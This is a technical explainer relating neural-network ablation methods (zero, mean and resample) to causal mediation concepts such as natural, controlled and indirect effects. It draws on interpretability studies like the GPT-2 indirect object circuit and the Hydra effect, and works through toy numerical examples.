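# What zero, mean and resample ablation measure: controlled, natural and interventional effects in neural networks

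## Direct and indirect effects, and the model runs that define them

Ablation means replacing the output of one part of a trained neural network with another value and measuring how the network's behaviour changes. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use it to decide which parts matter for a given behaviour. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares the practice to lesion studies in neuroscience, where a deficit after damage to a brain region counts as evidence that the region takes part in the behaviour. It lists the usual replacements: a vector of zeros, the part's average output over a set of inputs, its original output with random noise added, and its output on a different input.

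Causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics, measures how much of a treatment's effect on an outcome passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, survey interpretability research in these terms, with the network's input as the cause, its output as the effect, and every part in between as a possible mediator. They credit a 2020 paper by Vig and colleagues, which scored neurons and attention heads in this way, with popularising the approach. Their formula for a part's "indirect effect" compares an ordinary run of the network with a run on the same input in which the part takes an alternate value. The formula doesn't specify that value, which can come from another input, a mean over many inputs, or a constant such as zero.

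Mediation theorists distinguish several effects that share one name in this formula. The replacement value and the comparison run determine which effect an ablation estimates, so two studies of the same network can report different numbers for the same part without either being wrong.

### Heads, MLPs and the residual stream

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector starts the residual stream, a running sum at each token position that every layer adds to. A layer typically contains a set of attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Each head carries information between positions by computing a vector from a weighted mix of the stream at the current and earlier positions, then adding that vector to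 the stream at the current position. The MLP is a small network that works on each position separately and also adds its result to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most likely to come next.

A model run is a sequence of calculations in software, so a researcher can pause it once a head has produced its vector, replace that vector with another, and let the remaining layers continue from there. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) gives a typical example. The researchers run the model on one prompt and store a head's output at a chosen token position. They then run it on a second prompt, overwrite the head's output at that position with the stored one, and score the head by how far this shifts the model's output from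 one answer toward the other.

The layers after the head respond to the new value. Everything else carries on as before: what earlier layers wrote to the stream, and what the other heads in the same layer write to it, still comes from the original prompt and still reaches the later layers. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call this route the bypass, and they point out that the residual stream gives every component of a transformer one. A head is therefore one path among several from the prompt to the output, and this is the situation that mediation analysis deals with. (A component, here and below, is any part of the network whose output a researcher can replace during a run, usually an attention head or an MLP layer.)

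### The indirect object task

Much of the evidence on ablation comes from one small task in one small model, GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how the model continues sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong one is "John", the subject. The paper called this task indirect object identification and generated its sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and items.

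GPT-2 small does this well. Across 100,000 sentences, it gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The usual measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out in the difference.

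A causal question also needs a second prompt for comparison. Researchers call the original sentence the clean prompt and pair it with a counterfactual prompt that changes the feature under study. Wang and colleagues kept the template but put in three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Robert went to the store, Susan gave a drink to", so that no name is duplicated and no single answer stands out. Other researchers swap the two original names, which makes "John" the right answer. The metric for both prompts is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

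Wang and colleagues looked for the circuit for the task, meaning the part of the model's computation that is responsible for the behaviour. The circuit they found contains 26 heads. Roughly, some of these detect that "John" has occurred twice, others (the S-Inhibition Heads, where S stands for subject) steer attention away from the duplicated name, and the Name Mover Heads copy the remaining name to the output. There are also Backup Name Mover Heads, which do little in a normal run but take over the copying if a researcher knocks out the regular Name Movers. A head's effect can therefore depend on what the other heads are doing.

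Ablation is part of how a circuit is defined. Wang and colleagues measured what their circuit computes on its own by replacing the outputs of the heads outside it and recording the resulting logits. A circuit's output is therefore defined only once someone has chosen the replacements.

### Aspirin, and two kinds of question

The distinction between direct and indirect effects is easier to see in patients than in neural networks. Pearl, in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), imagines a drug that treats a disease but gives some patients headaches. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, the mediator in this example, which may act on the disease itself or change how well the drug works. A health authority that wants to know how much good the drug does given how people actually use aspirin should measure the total effect, by comparing treated with untreated patients without controlling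 their aspirin use.

Suppose doctors are deciding whether to tell patients on the drug to take aspirin or avoid it. They need to know what the drug does when everyone takes a given dose of aspirin, and what it does when nobody takes any. Pearl calls this kind of question prescriptive. The investigator sets the same aspirin dose for treated and untreated patients and compares their outcomes. The difference is the drug's controlled direct effect at that dose, and there is one such effect for each dose. Measuring it doesn't require knowing how much aspirin the patients would have taken if left alone.

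The manufacturer, by contrast, is thinking of reformulating the drug so that it no longer causes headaches, and wants to know whether the new version would still work. The right comparison is of outcomes with and without the drug, keeping each patient's aspirin intake at what it would be without the drug. Fixing one dose for everyone wouldn't answer the question, because patients would still take varying amounts of aspirin for headaches the drug doesn't cause. Pearl calls the manufacturer's question descriptive, and its answer is the natural direct effect.

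The natural direct effect can be zero when the controlled direct effect is not. Pearl's extreme case is a patient who takes aspirin if and only if treated, and for whom the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero for this patient because it holds aspirin at its untreated level, which is none, and the drug then does nothing. The controlled direct effect with aspirin present is not zero, because the drug works once aspirin intake is fixed above zero. The manufacturer needs the natural effect and the doctor needs the controlled one, so neither should be treated as an estimate of the other.

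Natural levels also appear in legal reasoning. Pearl quotes a US court's test for employment discrimination, which is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. "Everything else" here includes that employee's own qualifications. A controlled version would first assign every applicant the same qualifications. If the employer discriminated only among the well qualified, the result would depend on which qualifications were assigned.

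An indirect effect is the part of the influence that goes through the mediator, and it has only a natural version. To measure it in the aspirin patient, Pearl withholds the drug and gives the amount of aspirin that the patient would have taken with it. Any change then comes from the aspirin use that the drug would have induced. There is no controlled version because no dose of aspirin stops the drug itself from acting.

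The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates certain proteins in the body and then combines with them to fight the disease. The drug helps the patient, so its total effect is positive. But its direct effect is zero because the drug is useless without the activated proteins, and its indirect effect is zero because the proteins are useless without the drug.

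### The effects as differences between runs

In a network, each of these effects is the difference between two numbers that a researcher can get by running the model. Here x is the clean prompt and x' is the counterfactual prompt. M(x) is the component's output on x, and Y(x, m) is the metric, such as the logit difference, when the model runs on x with the component forced to output m. Forcing a component to output the value it would have produced anyway changes nothing, so an ordinary run gives Y(x) = Y(x, M(x)).

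The total effect needs two ordinary runs:

Total effect = Y(x) − Y(x')

It covers everything that the change of prompt does to the output, by whatever route.

For the controlled direct effect the researcher overwrites the component with the same value m in both runs, so that only the rest of the model can respond to the prompt:

Controlled direct effect at m = Y(x, m) − Y(x', m)

The value m can be one that no prompt produces. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (2020) notes that each value of the mediator has its own controlled direct effect. An attention head's output is a vector of real numbers, so it has infinitely many controlled direct effects.

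The natural direct effect requires a mixed run. The researcher runs the model on x', stores the component's output, and then runs it on x with the stored output in place:

Natural direct effect = Y(x, M(x')) − Y(x')

In the run that defines the natural direct effect, the prompt changes but the component keeps the activation it had on the original prompt. Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart (2019), in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher*, describe the same kind of mixed case as an "in-between world" and illustrate it with a made-up student, Bo. Bo's readiness for college is 4 without a preparatory programme and 9 with it. The programme also raises Bo's self-awareness, which is the mediator. If Bo attended but his self-awareness stayed at the level it would have had without the programme, his readiness would be 7. The natural direct effect is therefore 3 points, from 4 to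 7, and the mediator adds the other 2. The two effects have opposite signs for another made-up student, Ben, whose readiness falls from 8 to 6 directly and rises back to 7 through the mediator.

The step from 7 to 9 is the total indirect effect. In a network it is the change in the metric when the model stays on the clean prompt and only the component moves:

Total indirect effect = Y(x) − Y(x, M(x'))

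A researcher can equally well move the component while the model stays on the counterfactual prompt. This takes the opposite mixed run, with the clean value inserted into a run on x', and gives the pure indirect effect:

Pure indirect effect = Y(x', M(x)) − Y(x')

All the natural effects can be computed from four numbers: the outputs of the two ordinary runs, Y(x) and Y(x'), and of the two mixed runs, Y(x, M(x')) and Y(x', M(x)). The natural direct effect and the total indirect effect both contain Y(x, M(x')), which cancels when they are added, so their sum is exactly the total effect. The natural direct effect and the pure indirect effect share no mixed run, and their sum generally differs from the total effect. The protein example paired these two, which is why its effects did not add up. The pure indirect effect gives the total when added to Y(x) − Y(x', M(x)), the direct effect with the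 component held at its clean value.

The definitions of direct and indirect effects all agree in a linear model, a case Pearl (2014) works out in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*. Suppose the change of prompt moves the component by an amount a, and the metric is b times the prompt plus c times the component's value, with the prompt counted as 0 or 1. Then the total effect is b + ac, every direct effect is b whatever value the component is held at, and both indirect effects are ac, so a researcher can use whichever run is most convenient. Transformers are not linear. How strongly a head attends to a position depends on what other components have written there, and an MLP can respond to two inputs together in a way that it responds to neither alone. The definitions may therefore agree approximately for some components and prompts, but this is not guaranteed.

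Interventional effects, another family, are defined by replacing the component's value with a random draw from a stated distribution, so they belong in the discussion of random replacement.

### Why a network is an easier patient

Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, introduced the distinction between the two kinds of indirect effect in epidemiology. They also showed that even a randomised crossover trial, in which each subject goes through both exposure and non-exposure, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, describe an experiment that would separate them. The investigator would leave a subject unexposed, record the mediator, return the subject to their state before the experiment,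 and then expose them while holding the mediator at the recorded value. This is usually impossible with people, for example when the outcome is death. According to Pearl, this difficulty kept researchers from studying natural effects for nine years, until his 2001 paper gave conditions for estimating them from ordinary data.

In a neural network, a researcher can measure the mixed quantity Y(x, M(x')), which no trial can observe in a patient, by running the model twice. The researcher runs it on x', stores the component's output, then runs it on x with the stored output substituted. The first run doesn't affect the second otherwise, because the model has no memory of the previous prompt unless someone supplies it. Much of the mediation literature concerns whether data can reveal an effect at all, and that question mostly doesn't arise here. The researcher still has to choose the estimand,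 which is the exact quantity a study sets out to measure, as distinct from the procedure that estimates it. The ease of the procedure may make that choice easier to overlook, since any replacement value yields a number.

### Conflicting names

Authors use conflicting names for the natural effects. Robins and Greenland called them pure and total effects. Pearl kept their definition of the pure direct effect but called it the "natural direct effect", and his "natural indirect effect" is what other authors call the pure indirect effect. Vaidvanathan and colleagues use "natural indirect effect" for the total indirect effect.

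| Formula | Name from here on | Robins and Greenland | Pearl | Vaidvanathan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y(x, M(x')) − Y(x') | natural direct effect | pure direct effect | natural direct effect | pure direct effect |
| Y(x) − Y(x, M(x')) | total indirect effect | total indirect effect | minus the natural indirect effect of going from x to x' | natural indirect effect |
| Y(x', M(x)) − Y(x') | pure indirect effect | pure indirect effect | natural indirect effect | pure indirect effect |

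Pearl objects that an indirect effect defined so that it and the direct effect add up to the total effect describes a change in the reverse direction, which makes it awkward to compare with the direct effect. Vaidvanathan and colleagues follow the other convention because interpretability researchers more often start from the clean prompt and insert counterfactual values, which yields the total indirect effect. Papers on language models may use "natural indirect effect" in either sense, so it is worth checking the formula before comparing numbers.

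### One head in numbers

An invented head makes the differences concrete. Let the prompt take two values, x = 0 for the counterfactual prompt and x = 1 for the clean one, and let the head's output be a single number instead of a vector: M(0) = 1 on the counterfactual prompt and M(1) = 3 on the clean one. The metric is

Y(x, m) = 4x + m + x·m²

The term 4x is the prompt's contribution by routes that avoid the head. The term m is the head's own contribution, which is the same on either prompt. The last term, x·m², appears only when the model runs on the clean prompt, and it grows faster than the head's output. It represents later layers that amplify the head when the rest of the stream carries the right information. For example, a late head might pass on a name only if earlier heads have marked the other name as a duplicate.

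On the clean prompt the head produces 3, so Y(1) = 4 + 3 + 9 = 16. On the counterfactual prompt it produces 1 and the other terms are zero, so Y(0) = 1. The total effect is 15. There is no single answer to how much of that 15 is due to the head, because the last term depends on both the head and the clean prompt. In later sections we ablate this head in several ways and get five different results.

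## Two meanings of "direct effect": the prompt as cause and the component as cause

Every effect defined so far is an effect of changing the prompt, with the component as the mediator. Many interpretability papers use the same names for effects of changing the component itself while the prompt stays the same. The mediators are then the layers after the component, and the component's direct effect is the part of its contribution to the output that doesn't pass through those layers.

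A large direct effect means nearly opposite things in the two usages. If the prompt is the cause, the direct effect is the part of the prompt's effect that bypasses the component, so the component hardly matters when the direct effect is close to the total. If the component is the cause, a large direct effect means that it strongly changes the output by itself.

### Changing "nurse" to "man"

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treated the prompt as the cause in a study of gender bias, mostly in GPT-2 models. They measured bias as the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she" after a prompt such as "The nurse said that". For this prompt, the model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to 13.1. They defined the total effect as the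 proportional change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, which is about 92.6.

A neuron inside the model may carry some of this effect. Vig and colleagues measured the direct effect by changing "nurse" to "man" while keeping the neuron at its value for "nurse". They measured the indirect effect by leaving the prompt unchanged and giving the neuron its value for "man". Apart from the division by the starting ratio, these are the natural direct effect and the pure indirect effect.

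### The definitions in *The Hydra Effect*

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define all three effects with a component as the cause. The prompt x stays fixed. The component normally outputs M(x), and the researcher replaces this with m. Write L(x) for what the later layers output in an ordinary run, and L(x, m) for what they output once they have responded to the replacement. The paper subtracts the ordinary run from the ablated one, so a harmful ablation has a negative effect. In the reverse order, which makes each effect a drop in the metric, the definitions are:

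Component's total effect = Y(x) − Y(x, m)

Component's direct effect = Y(x) − Y(x, m, L(x))

Component's indirect effect = Y(x) − Y(x, M(x), L(x, m))

The component's total effect is the ablation drop. This is how far the metric falls, compared with an ordinary run, when a researcher replaces the component and lets everything after it respond.

To measure a component's direct effect, the researcher replaces the component's output but keeps the output of every later layer at its ordinary value. The change can then reach the logits only along the residual stream. A component at an earlier token position has no direct effect on the prediction at the final position, because only attention heads move information between positions. In the indirect object circuit, the S-Inhibition Heads work by redirecting the attention of the Name Mover Heads, so the effects of the S-Inhibition Heads should be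 mostly indirect.

For the component's indirect effect, the component goes back to its ordinary output while the later layers keep the outputs they had after the ablation. (The formula in the paper takes these outputs from a run on the replacement prompt, where the earlier layers would have changed too. The accompanying explanation, the effect a unit has "via downstream units", fits the version given here better.)

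The invented head from the previous section shows how far the two usages can differ. Its metric is Y(x, m) = 4x + m + x·m². On the clean prompt, the head outputs 3 and the metric is 16. If a researcher replaces the 3 with 1, the head's value on the counterfactual prompt, the metric falls by 10, to 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. The term m, which reaches the output directly, accounts for 2 of that drop, and the term x·m², which stands for the later layers, accounts for the other 8.

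| | Prompt as cause | Component as cause |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | the prompt | the head's output, from 3 to 1 |
| Mediator | the head | the later layers |
| Total effect | 15 | 10 |
| Direct effect | 5 | 2 |
| Indirect effect | 10 (total indirect effect) | 8 |

The drop of 10 is both the head's total effect and the prompt's total indirect effect, but only because the replacement value came from the counterfactual prompt. From here on, "direct effect" on its own means the prompt's direct effect, and the component's is always called "the component's direct effect".

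### Reading a component's direct effect off its output

A researcher could measure a component's direct effect by running the model with all the later layers frozen, but there is a shortcut based on how the model computes logits. The model first normalises the final residual stream, which is the sum of the token's starting vector and the layers' outputs. In the model that McGrath and colleagues studied, this means dividing the vector by σ, the root mean square of its entries, and then multiplying each entry by a fixed learned weight. The logit of a particular token is the dot product of the result with that token's column in the unembedding matrix, which is also fixed.

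Let w be the token's column with the learned weights already multiplied in, and let the layers' outputs be a₁, a₂ and so on. Leaving out the starting vector, which doesn't change, the logit is

logit = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)·w / σ

The only nonlinear step is the division, because σ depends on the whole sum. If the researcher holds σ at its value from the ordinary run, the logit splits into one term per layer. Now replace one layer's output a with ã and freeze the others. Their terms cancel, and the drop in the logit is

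(a − ã)·w / σ

Under zero ablation ã is zero, so the drop is a·w/σ. Researchers can compute this without an ablated run by multiplying the layer's ordinary output by w and dividing by σ, which they call unembedding the output. The result equals the component's direct effect under zero ablation. When the replacement comes from another prompt, the leftover term ã·w/σ is usually small, because a layer's output for an unrelated prompt seldom favours this particular token. This term is the only reason McGrath and colleagues give for calling unembedding an approximation to the direct effect.

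With σ fixed, the component's direct and indirect effects on a logit also add up exactly to its total effect, because the logit is a sum and each effect changes a different part of it. In a real ablated run σ changes too, so the sum need not be exact. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) ranks attention heads by unembedding and then ablates them. It warns that the ranking scores need not add up to the effect of the ablation, because both the final normalisation and the interactions between later components can be nonlinear.

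### Later layers that make up for the loss

McGrath and colleagues compared the two measures in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family of language models. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the answer is "baseball". The metric was the logit of the intact model's top token minus the average logit over the vocabulary. They scored each attention and MLP layer once by unembedding and once by ablation, using the layer's outputs on 15 other prompts from the dataset as replacements.

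They expected ablation to give the larger scores, because it removes what a layer writes to the output and may also disrupt later layers that depend on that layer. But on most prompts and layers, the ablation scores were smaller.

To find out why, they ablated one layer at a time and unembedded the outputs of all later layers again. In one example, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the top token after they ablated attention layer 18. They named this the Hydra effect. Many late MLP layers also lower the top token's logit in the intact model, and they lowered it less when an attention layer supporting that token was ablated. The paper calls this behaviour erasure.

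Together, the two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit at middle layers, so ablating an attention layer there with a direct effect of 1 would lower the logit by only about 0.3. At layer 23 of 32, a straight-line fit on the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' compensation. Early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect, while the last layers' effects were almost entirely direct. Wang and colleagues had suggested that Backup Name Mover Heads arise from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. The Chinchilla-style model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

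A small ablation drop is therefore weak evidence that a component does little. McGrath and colleagues illustrate two possible reasons for a small drop with a toy system in which one component outputs u and a later component's output depends on it. In the erasure case, the later component always subtracts the first one's output, so the final output is zero with or without the ablation. In the self-repair case, the later component outputs nothing unless the first is ablated, and then it outputs u in its place. In both cases the first component's direct effect is u and its ablation drop is zero, but its output reaches the end of an ordinary run only in the self-repair case.

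Rushing and Nanda (2024) later studied smaller components in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They replaced the outputs of single attention heads on ordinary text and measured self-repair as the gap between a head's direct effect and the drop caused by ablating it. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and ablating it causes a drop of only 0.2, later components have compensated for the other 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the direct effect that was lost.

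Part of the repair came from the normalisation factor that unembedding holds fixed. Rushing and Nanda examined a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model, where no other head or MLP comes after it. On the 2% of tokens where the head had its largest direct effect, ablation nearly always reduced the normalisation factor: on about 91% of them with a random replacement, 99% with the mean and all of them with zero. Dividing by a smaller number raises every positive logit. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15 and the head's direct effect is 0.5. Removing the head leaves 14.5, and if the smaller factor raises that by 2%, the logit becomes 14.79, a drop of 0.21 instead of 0.5. They estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair.

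In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found a much smaller share, at most 4.5% of the response they checked. They studied single neurons and similar small units in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judging whether statements were true or false. They also replaced a neuron's value with its value on a matched statement with the opposite answer. This need not shrink the residual stream as removing an output does, which probably explains some of the difference.

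Their main result concerns the toy system. In each model they found one or two neurons responsible for more than half of the verdict, and moved these in steps from their ordinary value to the opposite one. At each step they measured how much a later unit contributed. The contribution of a backup that switches on after a failure would stay flat at first and then rise. Instead, the contributions of most later units changed in nearly a straight line from the start. Of 81 such units, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these worked against the neurons being moved. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the opposition is already present in the intact model, and that ablation only removes what the later units were opposing. At least on this one task, this looks more like erasure than self-repair.

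### One successor head, three effects

The choice of which effect to measure can matter more than the choice of replacement value. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) studied attention heads that increment items in a sequence, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday" or "1" to "2". They ablated the strongest such head in Pythia-1.4B on ordinary text to find where the head improved the model's prediction. They then calculated what share of the improvement came from incrementing rather than from other behaviours, such as completing acronyms.

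An appendix repeats the analysis for all three effects. For the direct effect, the researchers let the model run normally and swapped the head's output for the replacement only at the end, so the swap could not affect any later layer. For the indirect effect, they ablated the head during the run and restored its original output at the end. For the total effect, they ablated the head and made no other change.

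| Share of the improvement due to incrementing | Mean replacement | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Head's direct effect | 38.2% | 33% |
| Head's total effect | 27% | 30% |
| Head's indirect effect | 6.5% | 5.8% |

Switching from the mean to a random replacement changed the share by at most about 5 percentage points, while switching from the direct to the indirect effect cut it to about a sixth. The head's influence through later layers seems to serve mostly other purposes. Gould and colleagues also argue that the direct effect is the largest of the three, but these percentages can't establish that, because they are shares of each effect and an effect of any size could have the same shares.

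The labels are easy to mix up even within one paper. The main text of *Successor Heads* describes "direct effect mean ablation" using the procedure that the appendix gives for the indirect effect. This is probably a wording error, since the appendix treats the main text's figure as a direct effect and reports a similar figure with random replacements.

### A chain and a collider

The 2025 journal version of *Causal Abstraction* draws different causal diagrams for mediation and ablation. Both consist of the prompt X, the output Y and a variable Z between them. In the mediation diagram, Z is the component's value, which the prompt sets and which affects the output. If the component carries the whole effect of the prompt, the indirect effect equals the total effect and the diagram is the chain X → Z → Y. If some of the effect bypasses the component, the diagram also needs an arrow from X to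 Y.

In the ablation diagram, Z is 0 if the component keeps the value that the prompt gives it and 1 if a researcher has replaced that value. The output Y depends on both the prompt X and Z, but X does not affect Z. Statisticians call this arrangement, X → Y ← Z, a collider.

In the collider, no path leads from the prompt through Z to the output, so Z isn't a mediator and the prompt has no indirect effect to measure. An ablation measures the effect of flipping the switch for a given prompt, which is the component's total effect. This can reveal that the model uses the component, but not what information the component passes on, because the diagram has no variable for that information.

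Most claims based on ablating single heads treat the component as the cause. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes the usual practice, in which a researcher sets a head's output to zero, measures performance again, and takes a drop as evidence that the head is causally responsible for some computation. The claim also requires that the ablation directly change only that head's output. One natural implementation instead zeroes part of the attention layer's output after the layer has mixed its heads together. On a copying task, its scores had almost no correlation with those from a correct implementation (0.057), and the two top-five lists had no head in common.

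Yet *Causal Abstraction* also describes mediation analysis as compatible with ablation, and Rushing and Nanda call their head replacements "causal mediation analysis", citing Vig and colleagues. The two diagrams can describe the same edit to the same run, but mediation analysis requires a second prompt for comparison. If the replacement is the component's value on a stated counterfactual prompt, the drop is part of the effect of changing the prompt. Holding the component at one constant under both prompts gives a controlled direct effect. Setting a head to zero on a single prompt measures only what the head does on that prompt.

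### Telling which meaning a paper uses

The quickest way to tell which meaning a paper uses is to compare the two runs whose difference it calls the direct effect. If the prompt differs between them and the component stays fixed, the prompt is the cause. If the prompt is the same and the later layers stay fixed, the component is the cause. The component is also the cause in any "direct effect" computed by unembedding its output. A drop measured on one prompt with the later layers recomputed is the component's total effect, even if the paper calls it something else. It is also an indirect effect of the prompt if the replacement value came from a stated counterfactual prompt.

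## Fixing a component at a constant: zero ablation and the controlled direct effect

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zeros. It is the simplest ablation to run because it needs neither a second prompt nor a reference dataset. The usual ablation drop, Y(x) − Y(x, m), compares a clean run with an ablated run on the same prompt x. It is therefore not a controlled direct effect, which compares runs on two prompts, Y(x, m) and Y(x', m), with the component fixed at m in both.

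The two quantities also tend to move in opposite directions. A head that does nothing has a drop of zero, and its controlled direct effect equals the total effect. A head that carries the whole effect usually has a large drop and a controlled direct effect of zero.

### What the counterfactual prompt adds

Ablation drops do give the controlled direct effect if the researcher measures them on both prompts and also knows the total effect. Subtract the drop on the counterfactual prompt from the drop on the clean one, and put the ordinary runs first:

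[Y(x) − Y(x, m)] − [Y(x') − Y(x', m)] = [Y(x) − Y(x')] − [Y(x, m) − Y(x', m)]

The first bracket on the right is the total effect, and the second is the controlled direct effect. Therefore

Total effect − controlled direct effect at m = drop on the clean prompt − drop on the counterfactual prompt

This is only a rearrangement of four numbers, so it holds for any network, any component and any constant.

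Epidemiologists call this difference the portion eliminated, because it is the part of an exposure's effect that would disappear if everyone's mediator were set to m. *Previous antiretroviral drug use compromises standard first-line HIV therapy* applies this to patients starting HIV treatment. Treatment fails more often in patients who have taken HIV drugs before, possibly because their virus is already resistant. The study fixes resistance at zero and divides the portion eliminated by the total effect. The result is the share of the effect that doctors could remove by giving every patient a fully active combination of drugs.

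For the invented head from the earlier sections, the metric is Y(x, m) = 4x + m + x·m², and the head outputs 3 on the clean prompt and 1 on the counterfactual prompt. Setting the head's output to zero lowers the metric from 16 to 4 on the clean prompt, a drop of 12, and from 1 to 0 on the counterfactual prompt, a drop of 1. The controlled direct effect is 4 and the total effect is 15. Both sides of the equation equal 11, since 15 − 4 = 12 − 1.

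The counterfactual drop is small here, but it can matter a great deal. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit of "Mary" on every prompt. Zeroing it lowers the metric by 2 on both the clean and counterfactual prompts, so the portion eliminated is zero. The head doesn't help determine which name is correct. The drop on the clean prompt alone would have suggested that it contributes to the task.

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* uses prompts in high-count and low-count versions. After the researchers set a group of heads to zero, the remaining contrast between the two versions is a controlled direct effect at zero.

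### A head that carries no information about the prompt

The portion eliminated can be nonzero even when both indirect effects are zero. Another invented head outputs 3 on both prompts, in a model with the metric 4x + x·m². Changing the prompt does not change the head's output, so both of its indirect effects are zero. The total effect is 13, the controlled direct effect at zero is 4, and the portion eliminated is 9. Zeroing the head removes a constant that later layers rely on to use what the rest of the model has computed, much as they might rely on a fixed bias term.

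The general relation follows from the fact that the total effect is the sum of the natural direct effect and the total indirect effect:

Portion eliminated = total indirect effect + (natural direct effect − controlled direct effect at m)

For the first invented head, this is 10 + (5 − 4) = 11. The extra 1 is a part of the direct effect that is present when the head has its counterfactual value of 1 and disappears when the head is set to zero.

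*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, a review, argues that if the effect of the exposure depends on the level of the mediator, subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect leaves a number with no meaningful causal interpretation. That seems too strong, because the number is still the amount by which the prompt's effect would shrink if the component were fixed. Part of that amount may come from the component changing with the prompt, and part from the prompt's effect depending on the component being there. A researcher therefore can't read it as the amount of information that passes through the component. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* makes the related point that, in its own ablations, removing heads can disrupt the model without moving its answer toward the opposite count in any controlled way.

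### When one set of prompts is enough

Studies of the indirect object task often run only clean prompts and score each one against its own correct answer. If the prompts come in suitable pairs, these scores can be enough to recover the controlled direct effect as a share of the total effect.

Start with "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and swap the two names throughout, which gives "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is now "John". Scored by its own right answer, the second prompt has a logit difference of "John" minus "Mary". Since Y always means "Mary" minus "John", this is −Y(x'). The average score of the pair is therefore

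½ [Y(x) − Y(x')]

or half the total effect. If the researcher inserts the same constant in both runs, the average score after ablation is ½ [Y(x, m) − Y(x', m)], or half the controlled direct effect. Averaging over all the pairs in the dataset and dividing one result by the other cancels the halves:

Average logit difference after ablation ÷ average logit difference before = average controlled direct effect ÷ average total effect

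The share of the effect that the ablation removes is the portion eliminated divided by the total effect, the same ratio as in the HIV study. For example, GPT-2 small's average logit difference of 3.56 would correspond to an average total effect of 7.12. If zeroing a head lowered the average logit difference to 2.67, 75% of it would remain, and the average controlled direct effect would be 75% of 7.12, or 5.34.

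The left side of the equation resembles "logit difference recovered", a score that circuit researchers already use. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) defines it as the ablated model's logit difference as a percentage of the full model's. The result above requires averaging the logit differences over prompts before dividing. Suppose the two prompts of a pair have logit differences of 4 and 2 in the full model and 2 each after ablation. The ratio of the averages is 67%, which is the controlled direct effect of 4 divided by the total effect of 6. Averaging the separate percentages, 50% and 100%, would give 75%.

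There are three other conditions:

- Both prompts of a pair must receive the same constant. Zero always meets this condition, and a mean meets it if both prompts get the same one.
- The dataset must contain the swapped version of each prompt. Large random samples come close, as long as each name is equally likely to be the right answer or the wrong one.
- The metric must change sign when the two answers trade places. A logit difference does this, but the log-probability of the right answer, which *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* uses on its copying task, does not.

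The choice of counterfactual matters less than one might expect. Miller and colleagues note that the task's templates come in two name orders, so a full dataset also contains "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". This sentence differs from the original only in who gives the drink. Pairing prompts this way gives the same averages, although individual pairs will differ. Prompts with three unrelated names also work. Each is scored as "Mary" minus "John" when it is the counterfactual for the original sentence, and as "John" minus "Mary" when it is the counterfactual for the swapped one. The two scores cancel, with or without the ablation, so the average drop on the unrelated prompts is zero and the average drop on the clean prompts is exactly the portion eliminated.

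None of this helps with a contrast like "nurse" versus "man" in the gender bias study, where the two prompts are not mirror images. To measure a controlled direct effect there, a researcher has to ablate the component on both prompts.

### Why there is no controlled indirect effect

Mediation theorists don't define a controlled indirect effect as a counterpart to the controlled direct effect. Isolating the indirect effect would require blocking the direct route while the component still responds to the change of prompt. Fixing the component prevents that response, and fixing something else doesn't block the direct route, as in Pearl's aspirin example.

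The nearest candidate for an indirect effect is the effect of changing the mediator while the exposure stays the same. Nguyen and colleagues reject it as "not in any sense an indirect effect of the exposure". The drop from zeroing a head on one prompt is an effect of this kind.

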